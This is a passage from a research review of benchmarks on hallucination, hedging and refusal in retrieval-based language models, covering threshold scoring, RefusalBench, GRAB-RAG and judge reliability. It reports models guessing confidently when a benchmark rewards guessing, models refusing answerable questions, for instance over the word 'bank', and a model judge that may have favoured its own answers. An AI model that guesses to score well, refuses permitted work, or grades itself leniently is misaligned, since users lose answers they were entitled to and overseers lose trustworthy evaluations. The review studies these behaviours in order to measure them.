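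### Penalising wrong answers

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages guessing. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, and saying "I don't know" earns none. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below an answer with errors. They think developers who optimise for such tests end up with models that give confident guesses when they are uncertain.

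Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is positive exactly when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A model that wants the best score should therefore answer only if its confidence is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

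The three invented models show how much the penalty matters. These are their total scores on the 300 items, counting every answer to an unanswerable item as wrong:

| Threshold | Refuses everything | Answers everything | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no penalty) | 0 | 90 | 76 |
| 50% (lose 1 point) | 0 | −120 | 32 |
| 75% (lose 3 points) | 0 | −540 | −56 |

Without a penalty, the model that answers everything scores highest. At the 75% threshold, the model that refuses everything scores highest, because only 63% of the selective model's answers are right. The selective model could do better if it followed the instruction and answered only when it was at least 75% sure. Scores also depend on the mix of items. If only 30 of the 300 items were unanswerable and the selective model kept the same error rates, it would score about 155 at the 75% threshold.

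Other tests have penalised errors, but Kalai and colleagues say that most didn't state the size of the penalty in the instructions. A model then can't adjust its caution to the penalty, and its ranking depends on whether its usual level of caution happens to fit. With a stated threshold, one model could be the best at every level. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a few specialised tests won't change what developers optimise for.

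They call it "behavioral calibration" when a model adjusts its answers to the stated threshold. A tester can check for it by comparing the model's accuracy and error rate at several thresholds, without asking for a confidence figure. They leave open whether current models do this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) examines that question for open models.

The rule has some gaps when evidence is flawed. It penalizes all errors equally, whether a model reports Harlow's revenue as $1 billion or $12 million. It gives no credit for the right reason. It also doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on something the user hasn't said. In Kalai and colleagues' example, someone who means landlines asks about phones and gets an answer about mobile phones.

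### Hedged answers

Threshold scoring still lets a model only answer or abstain. Someone who asks for Harlow's revenue might prefer "Probably $10 million, though the report is inconsistent" to a bare figure or no answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that models can signal uncertainty in other ways, but note that stating exact probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

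To score a hedge, a tester needs to know whether the wording becomes less certain when the evidence gets worse. Algoverse's *BLUFF-1000*, a 2025 benchmark from an AI research programme, has 500 questions in ten subject areas. Each comes with a clear set of sources and an ambiguous one, and with a model response for each set that has the right degree of certainty. Comparing a model's two responses to the same question shows whether its wording follows the evidence. These are the main metrics for wording and refusal:

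| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity Sensitivity Index | Whether the model lowers its confidence and hedges more when the sources are ambiguous |
| Source Set on Hedging | The change in the hedging rate between clear and ambiguous sources |
| Hedge precision | The share of hedges that appear when the model is wrong |
| Hedge recall | The share of wrong answers that contain a hedge |
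| Verbal Uncertainty Index | An F1 score for how well hedges pick out wrong answers |
| Lexical Overconfidence Index | Overconfident language in wrong answers |
| Refusal sensitivity | The difference in the refusal rate between ambiguous and clear sources |

The benchmark also measures whether the answers are correct and whether they stay faithful to the sources.

The metrics that reward hedging on wrong answers can conflict with those that reward hedging on bad evidence. If a model replies "Probably $10 million" to the contradictory Harlow passage and the grader accepts $10 million, the hedge lowers the model's precision, even though the contradiction justified it. For a system that must follow its documents, comparing its hedging on clear and ambiguous sources is the better guide.

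The benchmark counts a response as a refusal when the model's confidence falls below the 15th percentile. If that percentile is calculated from the same model's responses, every model will refuse about 15% of the time, so only the difference in refusal rates between clear and ambiguous sources is informative.

Algoverse tested seven models and found that none of them matched its hedging to the quality of the sources. The abstract of *BLUFF-1000* describes the results more cautiously, as "initial indications" that are "not definitive".

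In *I Don't Know* (2026), a RAG system using a GPT model answered confidently on 22 of 30 questions when it had relevant passages and on 19 when the passages were incomplete, so its tone barely reflected the loss of evidence. With a Mistral model, the number fell from 19 to 8. Both systems were almost always uncertain when the passages were irrelevant, which is much easier to notice than incompleteness.

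Adding a step in which the GPT system reflected on its uncertainty reduced its confident answers from 19 to 6 when passages were incomplete, but also from 22 to 12 when passages were relevant. Scoring only the incomplete passages would hide the loss of almost half the confident answers to well-supported questions.

#### Whether hedges carry information

Hedges can be informative when models use them. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a system that separately reports what the documents say and what the model believes. The table shows how often the model's belief was correct for each wording it used.

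| Wording | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| No hedge or confidence word | 58.7% | 61.1% |

For both models, accuracy fell as the wording became less certain. But 67% of Qwen's answers had no word showing how certain the answer was, and a reader who took these as confident would be wrong about 40% of the time. "Likely" was also too strong a word for Qwen's answers, since less than half of those that used it were right.

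Studies differ on how well a model's wording reflects the accuracy of its answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 80 models on a hard multiple-choice test and found that confidence inferred from wording was better calibrated than either stated numbers or word probabilities. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) used a small program to convert hedges into confidence scores on questions with short factual answers, and found that most leading models, including GPT-5, did poorly unless they had carefully designed prompts. These findings can both be true, because the tests differ in format and wording could still be poorly calibrated even if it is better than the alternatives.

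Neither of these measures shows whether a hedge fits the documents. If a figure is $10 million on page 4 and $12 million on page 31, a metric that checks only for support will pass an unhedged answer of "$10 million" because page 4 supports it. *ConflictScore* (2026) addresses this by checking each claim in a response for overconfidence when the sources disagree.

### Questions with several parts

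The evidence may also answer only some parts of a question. The model should then answer those parts and withhold an answer to the rest, so a single score for the whole response is too coarse. Mohammadi wrote a small test that scores each part separately.

The test set has five scenarios about UK immigration, studying abroad and software. In each, a user asks a three-part question, and the model receives reference material on one, two or all three parts. Each scenario has six versions of the material, which makes 30 cases with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones.

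Many of the incomplete versions make it easy to give an unsupported answer. In one scenario, a visa applicant asks whether they must pay a health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the answer applies to their family. One version states that the applicant must pay and that family members have the same entitlement as the main visa holder, but it omits what that entitlement is. The material therefore doesn't establish that healthcare is free for everyone, though it would be easy to assume so.

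A judge gives each part one of six verdicts. The examples below are invented replies to a student whose material includes the English score most programmes require (6.5) but not the grade average.

| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | "Most programmes require 6.5." |
| Answer plus unsupported claim | "You need 6.5." |
| Unnecessary withholding | "I can't tell you what English score you need." |
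| Correct withholding | "The material doesn't cover grade averages." |
| Unsupported claim | "I'm not certain, but 70% is usually enough." |
| Refusal | The model declines on safety or policy grounds. |

The rules count a hedged claim as a claim, and an added claim counts against the model even if it is true. They allow advice unless it states a fact. They also allow a response to skip any part of the question that the evidence doesn't cover, which is lenient because a user may not notice the omission.

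Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B under two conditions. In the first, the models got the reference material with no guidance on how to use it. The second added one sentence telling them to answer only from the material and to say so if it didn't cover part of the question. Each case ran five times per condition, for 150 responses and 450 verdicts. Repetition mattered because a setting meant to make responses repeatable had proved unreliable. In an earlier trial, nine of ten runs of one case got matching verdicts, but three more runs six days later all got the opposite verdict.

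| | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, with instruction | Llama, no instruction | Llama, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims (share of uncovered parts) | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Added claims (share of covered parts) | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Unnecessary withholding (share of covered parts) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| Correct answer or correct withholding (share of all parts) | 54% | 99% | 44% | 87% |
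| Safety or policy refusals (share of all parts) | 1% | 0% | 12% | 2% |

All rows except the last exclude the parts that a model refused on safety or policy grounds. If Mohammadi had counted those refusals as correct withholding, Llama's rate of unsupported claims when it wasn't given the instruction would have been about 81% instead of 90%. A model that refused harmless questions would also have looked more careful.

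A one-sentence instruction removed nearly all the gap-filling, so the high rates reflect the models' default behavior rather than a limit on their ability. The instruction also made Llama withhold some answers that the material did supply.

Most of the remaining errors were answers stronger than the source supported. A statement that many job sites prohibit bots became a flat "No", and "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" became a need for explicit consent. These errors are easy to miss because the topic, figure and source are correct and only a qualifier is missing. A test that scores only the decision to answer or refuse would count them as correct.

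### How far to trust the judge

These overstated answers were also difficult for judges to score. Mohammadi labelled three samples of 30 parts by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the first round, which had no verdict for added claims, the labels matched the judge's verdicts on 28 parts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Both disagreements involved answers with an added claim, so Mohammadi added a verdict for such claims. Agreement then fell to 18 parts, with a kappa of 0.45.

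Of the 12 disagreements, Mohammadi attributed five to his own mistakes and three to the judge, and considered four borderline. In the third round, after he clarified the rules, he and the judge agreed on 20 parts (kappa 0.52) with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, and on 22 parts (kappa 0.61) with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both he and the judge could easily tell whether a response answered a part, but they couldn't reliably tell whether it slightly overstated the material.

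RAGAS faithfulness, a ready-made metric, measures the share of a response's statements that the context supports. Mohammadi used it to detect which of 20 hand-labelled responses contained an unsupported claim. It agreed with the labels on 15, compared with 19 for the judge. It gave every response less than a perfect score, so it did no better than a rule that called all 20 faulty. It counted statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the context doesn't contain them, which makes it a poor choice for any test in which withholding an answer can be correct.

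#### Changing the judge

Claude Haiku 4.5 was both one of the models tested and the original judge. When Mohammadi had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade the same responses, the scores changed considerably. This table shows the share of all parts that each model handled correctly.

| | Haiku as judge | Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku's responses, no instruction | 54% | 30% |
| Llama's responses, no instruction | 44% | 32% |
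| Haiku's responses, with instruction | 99% | 90% |
| Llama's responses, with instruction | 87% | 81% |

Without the instruction, Haiku was 10 points ahead under its own grading, with a 95% interval from 1 to 19. Under Sonnet's grading it was 2 points behind, with an interval from 11 behind to 8 ahead, so the data no longer showed a difference. With the instruction, Haiku was ahead under both judges, by 12 and 9 points.

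The main finding also held under Sonnet's grading. The instruction cut unsupported claims from 85% to 2% for Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama. But added claims were much more common than they had seemed. With the instruction in place, Sonnet found them in 17% of Haiku's covered parts and 19% of Llama's.

Haiku may have favoured its own responses. Without the instruction, changing the judge raised the measured rate of added claims from 25% to 56% for Haiku's responses, but only from 26% to 41% for Llama's. Mohammadi thinks most of the change reflects general leniency, and notes that the two models write differently, so the data can't show how much is favouritism. Both judges come from the same company, and one person wrote the cases, the rules and the hand labels. The results are best read as a warning about judges, since 30 cases are too few to rank models.

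Mohammadi recommends using more than one judge, reporting agreement with human labels separately for each verdict, and repeating the human check whenever the rules or the judge change. He also cites a 2026 study by Norman, Rivera and Hughes in which the ranking of 21 judges changed from one benchmark to another. A judge that did well on a different task may therefore need checking again on this one.

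Hedged wording could also cause scoring errors. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) uses 5,120 short factual items to test whether hedges sway a judge's verdict in several languages. If a judge gives higher scores to confident wording, it will penalise the hedging that a test of flawed evidence should reward.

RefusalBench is set up similarly to Mohammadi's original test, because Claude Sonnet 4 judged the single-passage set and also took the test. The risk is smaller for refusals, where grading only compares the model's refusal code with the expected one. It is greater for answers, where the judge's choice between a 3 and a 4 determines whether the answer counts as correct.

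## When leading models of 2025 refused and when they answered

In June and July 2025, Muhamed and colleagues ran RefusalBench on nine leading models, using one set of questions with single passages and another with ten passages. Across both sets, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest answer accuracy, 71.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy, 73.0%, both on single passages. Refusal accuracy is the share of unanswerable items that a model refuses for the right reason. With ten passages, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal accuracy was 36.1%, and the highest was DeepSeek-R1's, at 47.4%.

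| Model | False refusals, one passage | Missed refusals, one passage | Refusal accuracy, one passage | False refusals, ten passages | Missed refusals, ten passages | Refusal accuracy, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.2% | 10.9% | 73.0% | 26.4% | 47.0% | 36.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 33.0% | 11.0% | 67.5% | 42.4% | 35.4% | 45.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.3% | 11.6% | 63.2% | 41.1% | 37.4% | 43.7% |
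| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7% | 10.1% | 62.3% | 53.6% | 29.7% | 47.4% |
| Nova Pro | 29.3% | 13.6% | 57.8% | 79.6% | 10.0% | 35.5% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% | 52.0% | 32.9% | 47.9% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% | 51.8% | 89.1% | 6.0% | 39.9% |
| Nova Premier | 29.3% | 15.7% | 47.9% | 20.7% | 53.7% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.5% | 15.0% | 46.3% | 28.7% | 47.1% | 27.8% |

DeepSeek-R1's first place on ten passages is fragile. It leads Claude Opus 4 by 1.5 points, and its score has a standard error of 1.9. It also did best on false premises, which are by far the most common flaw in that set and account for more than half of its correct refusals. If the six kinds of flaw counted equally, Claude Opus 4 would come first with 40% and DeepSeek-R1 fifth with 34%.

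### Cautious and permissive models

GPT-4o refused more often than o4-mini, whether or not the passage supported an answer. Given 100 single passages with a harmless flaw, GPT-4o would wrongly refuse to answer about 63 times and o4-mini about 18 times. Given 100 passages that don't support an answer, GPT-4o would wrongly answer about 4 times and o4-mini about 22 times.

Whether it is better to refuse more often depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. When half are, GPT-4o makes about 2.6 extra false refusals for each missed refusal it avoids. When only a tenth are, it makes about 24 extra false refusals for each one avoided. That rate might be acceptable in a system that gives drug doses, but few people would accept it in one that looks up company revenues.

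Models with more false refusals tended to have fewer missed ones. Muhamed and colleagues report a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates on single passages, where −1 would mean that the models lay exactly on a downward-sloping line. The nine pairs of rates in the table give −0.91. It's unclear why the published figure is weaker, but it may include some of the smaller models in the study. On ten passages, the nine pairs give −0.99.

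Muhamed and colleagues conclude that models must be either too cautious or too permissive. We should expect some trade-off, because a model that refuses more readily will refuse more often when it should answer and answer less often when it should refuse, even if it is no better at recognising flaws. But a correlation across models doesn't show that a developer can reduce one error only by increasing the other. On single passages, Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

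The gap between a model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable items separates skill from caution, because a model that refused at random would have the same rate on both. On single passages, o4-mini had the largest gap of the nine models, at 61 points. It refused 78.5% of the unanswerable items and 17.8% of the answerable ones. GPT-4o had the smallest gap, at 33 points. On ten passages, GPT-4o refused answerable items almost as often as unanswerable ones, at 89.1% and 94.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest gap on that set, at only 27 points.

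Some of the false refusals look like plain misjudgement. Muhamed and colleagues report that some models refused financial questions because "bank" has more than one meaning, although the context made the meaning clear. Models also refused over minor discrepancies between numbers, which would be like refusing because Harlow's figure is $10 million on page 4 and $9.98 million on page 31.

### Right to refuse, wrong about the reason

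GPT-4o refused 95.7% of the unanswerable single-passage items but gave the expected reason for only 54.1% of those refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 89.1% and gave the expected reason for about 82% of those. Muhamed and colleagues take this as evidence that detecting a flaw and categorising it are separate skills.

The next table averages the nine models' responses to unanswerable items. The remaining responses gave some other wrong reason.

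| Flaw | Answered, one passage | Expected reason, one passage | "Missing information", one passage | Answered, ten passages | Expected reason, ten passages | "Missing information", ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50% | 31% | 13% | 32% | 38% | 20% |
| Contradiction | 12% | 83% | 2% | 44% | 42% | 9% |
| Missing information | 12% | 88% | (expected) | 57% | 29% | (expected) |
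| False premise | 4% | 53% | 40% | 12% | 53% | 23% |
| Granularity mismatch | 6% | 8% | 82% | 53% | 3% | 32% |
| Epistemic mismatch | 10% | 50% | 36% | 33% | 26% | 16% |

Muhamed and colleagues describe granularity mismatches as nearly unsolvable. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the expected reason for 31.1% of the single-passage items, no other model reached 10%, and three models scored zero. But the models refused 94% of these items, so their difficulty was mostly in identifying the category. They mostly called the problem missing information, which reasonably describes some of the items, given the disputed labels. When given ten passages, the models answered more than half of the granularity items instead of refusing.

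Ambiguity shows the reverse pattern. The models answered half of the ambiguous single-passage items, so they often failed at the first step. (Some of these answers may have been right, since ambiguity was the hardest flaw to write and did worst in the human audit.)

"Missing information" was also the usual reason for false refusals. The models refused 34% of the answerable single-passage items on average, and gave this reason for about three in five of those refusals. Muhamed and colleagues think that relying on one category suggests a shallow understanding of uncertainty. That's possible, but a model could understand the flaw and still pick that code, which fits almost any unanswerable question. The models were told to reply with only the code, so we can't tell from the results whether a model misunderstood the flaw or misapplied the order of precedence.

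The mistake matters most when the premise is false, because it may send the user looking for a figure that doesn't exist, as with Harlow's Mars division.

### From one passage to ten

Claude Sonnet 4's refusal accuracy fell from 73.0% with one passage to 36.1% with ten, mainly because it answered more often. Its refusal rate on unanswerable items fell from 89.1% to 53.0%. It also became worse at giving the reason for refusing, but its refusal accuracy would still have dropped to 43% if only its refusal rate had changed.

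The model's refusal accuracy fell from 89.5% to 25.1% on contradictions and from 89.6% to 14.3% on missing information, but rose from 39.4% to 63.3% on ambiguity. The instructions may explain the rise, because the ten-passage version told models to look for linguistic problems first and to refuse an ambiguous question even if one reading seemed more likely.

Other models became more cautious with more passages. The false refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro rose from 29.3% with a single passage to 79.6% with ten. Nova Premier had the same rate with a single passage, but with ten its false refusals fell to 20.7% and its missed refusals rose from 15.7% to 53.7%. A model's behaviour with a single passage doesn't predict whether a longer context will make it refuse too much or too little.

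Muhamed and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the complexity of working with several documents. This is plausible, but the two sets also differ in their questions, sources, instructions and mix of flaws. A cleaner experiment would add nine irrelevant passages to each damaged single-passage item and keep everything else the same.

In the ten-passage set, average answer quality ranged from about 38% in business and industry to 57% in law and government. Refusal accuracy varied less, from about 33% in science to 40% in finance. Each field has only 20 base questions, so a few awkward ones could account for much of the differences between fields. No model had both the best answers and the best refusals in any field.

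### Whether subtle flaws are harder to catch

Refusals rose by an average of 47 points from low to medium intensity, and most of that rise was correct behaviour. Only the change from medium to high intensity is evidence of whether models overlook subtle flaws.

Muhamed and colleagues report detailed results of that step for three models on each set. The table gives the share of unanswerable single-passage items that each model answered, first at medium and then at high intensity.

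| Flaw | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 25% → 6% | 19% → 7% | 25% → 11% |
| Granularity mismatch | 19% → 2% | 16% → 1% | 44% → 2% |
| Epistemic mismatch | 12% → 7% | 10% → 1% | 24% → 13% |
| Contradiction | 6% → 11% | 13% → 15% | 15% → 35% |
| False premise | 0% → 2% | 0% → 3% | 3% → 13% |

For the first three flaws, the models missed fewer refusals when the flaw was severe, as expected if subtle flaws are harder to catch. For contradictions and false premises, severe flaws led to more missed refusals. Most of these increases are small enough to be chance, but o4-mini's increase on contradictions is too large to be chance.

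One possible explanation is that an extreme contradiction is easier to dismiss. If page 4 gives Harlow's revenue as $10 million and page 31 gives $12 million, neither figure looks wrong. If page 31 gives $1 billion, a model may treat that figure as a misprint and answer $10 million. It would then have detected the flaw and, perhaps sensibly, disregarded it.

When given ten passages, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed fewer refusals at high intensity than at medium for all six kinds of flaw. Claude Opus 4, for example, answered 61% of the medium-intensity contradictions and 37% of the high-intensity ones. This supports the view that subtle flaws are harder to catch among many passages, but the two levels use different levers, so the flaws differ in more than how visible they are.

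### Confidence that hardly varies

The models stated the highest confidence level for 73% to 99% of their responses. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest calibration error, 0.286, but even it was right on only 68.5% of the responses it was most confident about. A user couldn't have used these confidence levels to decide which responses to check.

Every model had a lower calibration error on refusals (0.226 to 0.519) than on answers (0.406 to 0.580). Muhamed and colleagues conclude that models are better calibrated when they refuse. But the stated confidence was nearly constant, so the difference mostly means that refusals were right more often than answers. That higher accuracy depends on the test's large share of unanswerable items.

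Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 faced 1,000 single-passage questions of which only 100 were unanswerable, and kept the error rates it had in the test.

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 519 | 102 | 84% |
| Refusals | 73 | 306 | 19% |

At a constant confidence of 95%, its answers would now be much better calibrated than its refusals. The model hasn't changed at all. (The calculation assumes that the answerable questions come with small flaws like those in the test, so it probably overstates the false refusals on clean documents.)

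### Percentages of different things

Some published figures are easy to misread because their denominators differ. Muhamed and colleagues give 88.4% both as the share of unanswerable single-passage items that GPT-4o refused and as the share of all its responses that were refusals. Only the second is right. Their chart shows 95.7% for the first share, which matches the missed refusal rate of 4.3% and resolves the discrepancy mentioned in the discussion of scoring.

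They also describe wrong answers as rare, at under 3% of all responses on single passages, but most of those responses were refusals. When models did answer an answerable item, they were wrong 11% to 19% of the time, depending on the model. The leading models had answered all the original questions correctly, so the small flaws seem to have led to some wrong answers as well as false refusals.

A third problem affects the headline score. GPT-4o's false refusals made up 13.9% of all its single-passage responses and 62.8% of its responses to answerable items, which is possible only if about 22% of the items were answerable. In the published set, 33.5% are. The detailed results point the same way. For high-intensity ambiguity, every rate printed for the three models is a multiple of a quarter, as if there had been four such items and not the 71 in the published set. (I left ambiguity out of the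 table on intensity for this reason.)

The single-passage scores therefore probably come from a different selection of items than the one described. If I weight Claude Sonnet 4's results for each flaw by the published item counts, its refusal accuracy is about 67%, not 73.0%. It still ranks first, and the other models' scores drop by 3 to 8 points. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1 on ten passages reproduces the published 47.4%.

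### Models released since

These results don't describe current models. The conference version of the RefusalBench paper appeared in March 2026, but its headline results are the same ones Muhamed and colleagues reported in October 2025. Nobody appears to have published RefusalBench scores for models released in 2026.

*LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models use retrieved passages in Japanese and English, measured how often models abstained despite having enough information. The average rate for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a large model with downloadable weights, was 12%. The lowest false refusal rate among the nine models on RefusalBench's single passages was higher, at 17.8%. The comparison is loose because those nine didn't include this Qwen model, and RefusalBench's planted flaws and list of refusal codes could both have raised its rates.

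Developers' own tests cover related behaviour. Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model avoided making things up on 93.8% of prompts that referred to something absent, such as an attachment the user forgot to include. It was honest on 80.0% of questions with false premises, up from 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. A missing attachment is much easier to notice than a missing sentence in an otherwise relevant report, so the first figure is weak evidence of how the model would handle a damaged Harlow passage. In June, Anthropic described hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

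The closest thing to a matched-pair test of current models comes from *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026). It tested three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, as agents on 18 data-analysis tasks. Each question included the option to say that the data were insufficient. With the data intact, the agents never chose this option, and 97% of their answers were right. After the testers removed some of the data, the agents chose it in 57% of runs.

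Encouragingly, the models never refused when the evidence was undamaged, a condition RefusalBench doesn't test. But if the withdrawn data were essential, the models should also have refused in the other 43% of runs, where they answered even though refusing was one of the options.

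## Evidence that is wrong or contradicts itself

When a tester replaces a true fact in a passage with a false one, the result can look just like a good passage. It has no gap that the model could notice, as it would if the tester had removed the fact.

RefusalBench leaves such cases out, but Yohanes Andre Setiawan's *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tests them with a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. It has 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages. Each question comes with up to four versions of the evidence, each containing five passages.

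| Version | The five passages | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | All five are relevant | Answer |
| Degraded | Three are relevant and two are on a similar topic but don't contain the answer | Answer |
| Missing | None contains the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One altered passage supports a wrong answer, and the other four don't contain any answer | Abstain |

(Each question has only one or two relevant passages, so the first two versions repeat them.)

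### Planting a wrong name

To make the misleading version, a program finds the right answer in a relevant passage and identifies its type, such as a person, a country or an organisation. It then replaces every mention of the answer with another name of the same type, and of similar length where possible, from a pool collected across the dataset. For the question of who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", the original passage says that Tami Lynn was born in 1942 in New Orleans, and the altered passage gives the same details about Anne Archer.

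The program alters dates and numbers in a similar way. It shifts years by 10, 20 or 30, so the date of Mount Etna's last eruption changes from 2017 to 1997. It changes most other numbers by 10% to 30%.

The program found an acceptable swap for 532 of the 1,000 questions. Setiawan checked 200 of these by hand and rated 59% as fluent, 28% as borderline and 13% as broken. In one borderline case, "Don Shula" became "Linda Warren", but Shula still retired in the next sentence. In a broken one, the Republic of Indonesia's opponent in a conflict became the Samuel Adams Brewery. Excluding the broken swaps raised the average rate of answering misleading items only slightly, from 33.0% to 34.1%.

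### Five ways of deciding whether to abstain

Setiawan tested three small models, Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, under five policies. The models have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The first policy is an instruction to answer using only the context. The second adds an instruction to abstain if the context doesn't contain enough information, and the third has the model reason step by step about whether it does before deciding. Of the last two, one compares the model's answer with what the model learned in training, and the other compares the passages with it.

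The table averages the results over the three models and two datasets.

| Policy | Answered, missing evidence | Answered, misleading evidence | Answered, supportive evidence | False refusals, supportive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Told to abstain if information is insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Reasons about sufficiency first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
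| Compares its answer with memory | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Checks the passages against memory | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column covers only questions that a model answered correctly from supportive passages under the second policy, so the rate for that policy is zero by definition. But the policy also turned 378 answers to questions with supportive evidence into abstentions, and 173 of those answers had been correct.

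With the instruction to abstain, no model answered more than 3% of the questions with missing evidence on either dataset, but models answered an average of 41.6% of the questions with misleading evidence. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name or number, and 3% gave the right one.

The wording of the instruction largely explains the difference. It tells the model to abstain if the context "does not contain enough information to answer the question". The passage about Anne Archer does contain enough information, but the information is false. The altered passage would also be sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, because it supports a plausible answer. Step-by-step reasoning adds little because the model is still reasoning about whether it has enough information, which it does.

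#### What the average hides

Under the second policy, the models answered 43% to 74% of the misleading items from Natural Questions, but only 14% to 28% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that swapping a name in HotpotQA often breaks the chain of facts, and that the model may detect the break.

HotpotQA questions need two passages, but the misleading version includes only one, altered, among four that don't help. The evidence may therefore be incomplete as well as wrong, and a model that abstains could instead be following the instruction about missing information. The Natural Questions results are easier to interpret because one passage is enough. They average 63%, so the headline figure of 41.6% probably understates the problem.

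It is also hard to tell how often the models detected an error. On Natural Questions, they answered 59% to 91% of the degraded items, only 16 to 19 percentage points more than for the misleading items. This comparison is rough because only 202 of the 500 questions have a misleading version, and the degraded version has three relevant passages instead of one. A better control would put the original passage about Tami Lynn among the same four unhelpful ones. If models answered that version as often as the misleading one, the false name would not have affected how often they refused.

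#### Checking against memory

Under the fourth policy, the model answers once from the passages and once from memory. The system abstains if the two answers differ and the model states a confidence of at least 50 out of 100 in the remembered answer. This cut the answers to misleading items to 13.3%, but it made the system refuse half of the questions the model could answer from good passages.

Without any passages, the models correctly answered only 12% of the questions that had a misleading version. Yet when they answered from memory, their stated confidence averaged 91. They then relied on confident but wrong memories over correct documents.

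The fifth policy uses a separate small model to check whether any passage contradicts the remembered answer. It refuses fewer good questions, but it can't help when the remembered answer matches the wrong answer in the altered passage.

In a further test with Llama on Natural Questions, Setiawan gave this check the right answer in place of the remembered one. False refusals on supportive passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, and the rate of answering misleading items stayed about the same, at 6.9% compared with 7.4%. The check therefore works quite well if it has something reliable to compare the passages with, although a real system wouldn't have the right answer to hand. (With degraded passages it still refused 58% of the questions that the model could answer.)

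Memory is even less useful for a company's private documents. Harlow's revenue is not in any model's memory, so there would be nothing to compare. Phi-4-mini had little to compare on HotpotQA, where it declined to answer 95% of the questions from memory. Comparing answers reduced its rate on misleading items only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

### Whether repeating a false passage is a mistake

These policies all require the model to answer from the context alone. Nothing in the altered passage shows that Anne Archer is the wrong name, so a model that answers with it has arguably followed the policy.

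*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) would count it as correct. The benchmark has about 4,900 problems of three types. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests that includes FaithEval, sets out the expected responses. A model should reply "unknown" or similar if the context has no answer, report a conflict if the documents disagree, and follow the context if it contradicts common knowledge. FaithEval's full title gives an example of such a contradiction, a moon made of marshmallows.

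No simple reply to the Tami Lynn question would satisfy both rules.

| Reply to the altered passage | FaithEval's rule for false contexts | GRAB-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| "Anne Archer" | Correct | Failure |
| "Tami Lynn" | Wrong | Failure |
| Abstains | Wrong | Correct |

GRAB-RAG tests whether a model recognises unreliable evidence. It counts the true answer as a failure because a model can give that answer from memory without recognising that the evidence is unreliable.

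#### The case for following the passage

*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for step-by-step reasoning, defines a step as faithful to the context if the supplied references support each of its claims directly or through valid deduction. The answer "Anne Archer" meets this definition. A user who gets this answer can trace it to the document and correct the error there. If the model sometimes replaced the document's answer with its own, the user would have to check both.

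A document may also be more accurate than the model's memory. On these questions, the models' memories were usually wrong, and some would be out of date. One question in GRAB-RAG is about who is president of India "in present time". The dataset's answer is Ram Nath Kovind, and the program replaced that name with Jaime Jarrín. But Droupadi Murmu succeeded Kovind in 2022, so a newer passage would name Murmu. If a model's memory contains only Kovind, it provides no more basis for rejecting Jarrín than for rejecting Murmu.

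#### The case for counting it as a failure

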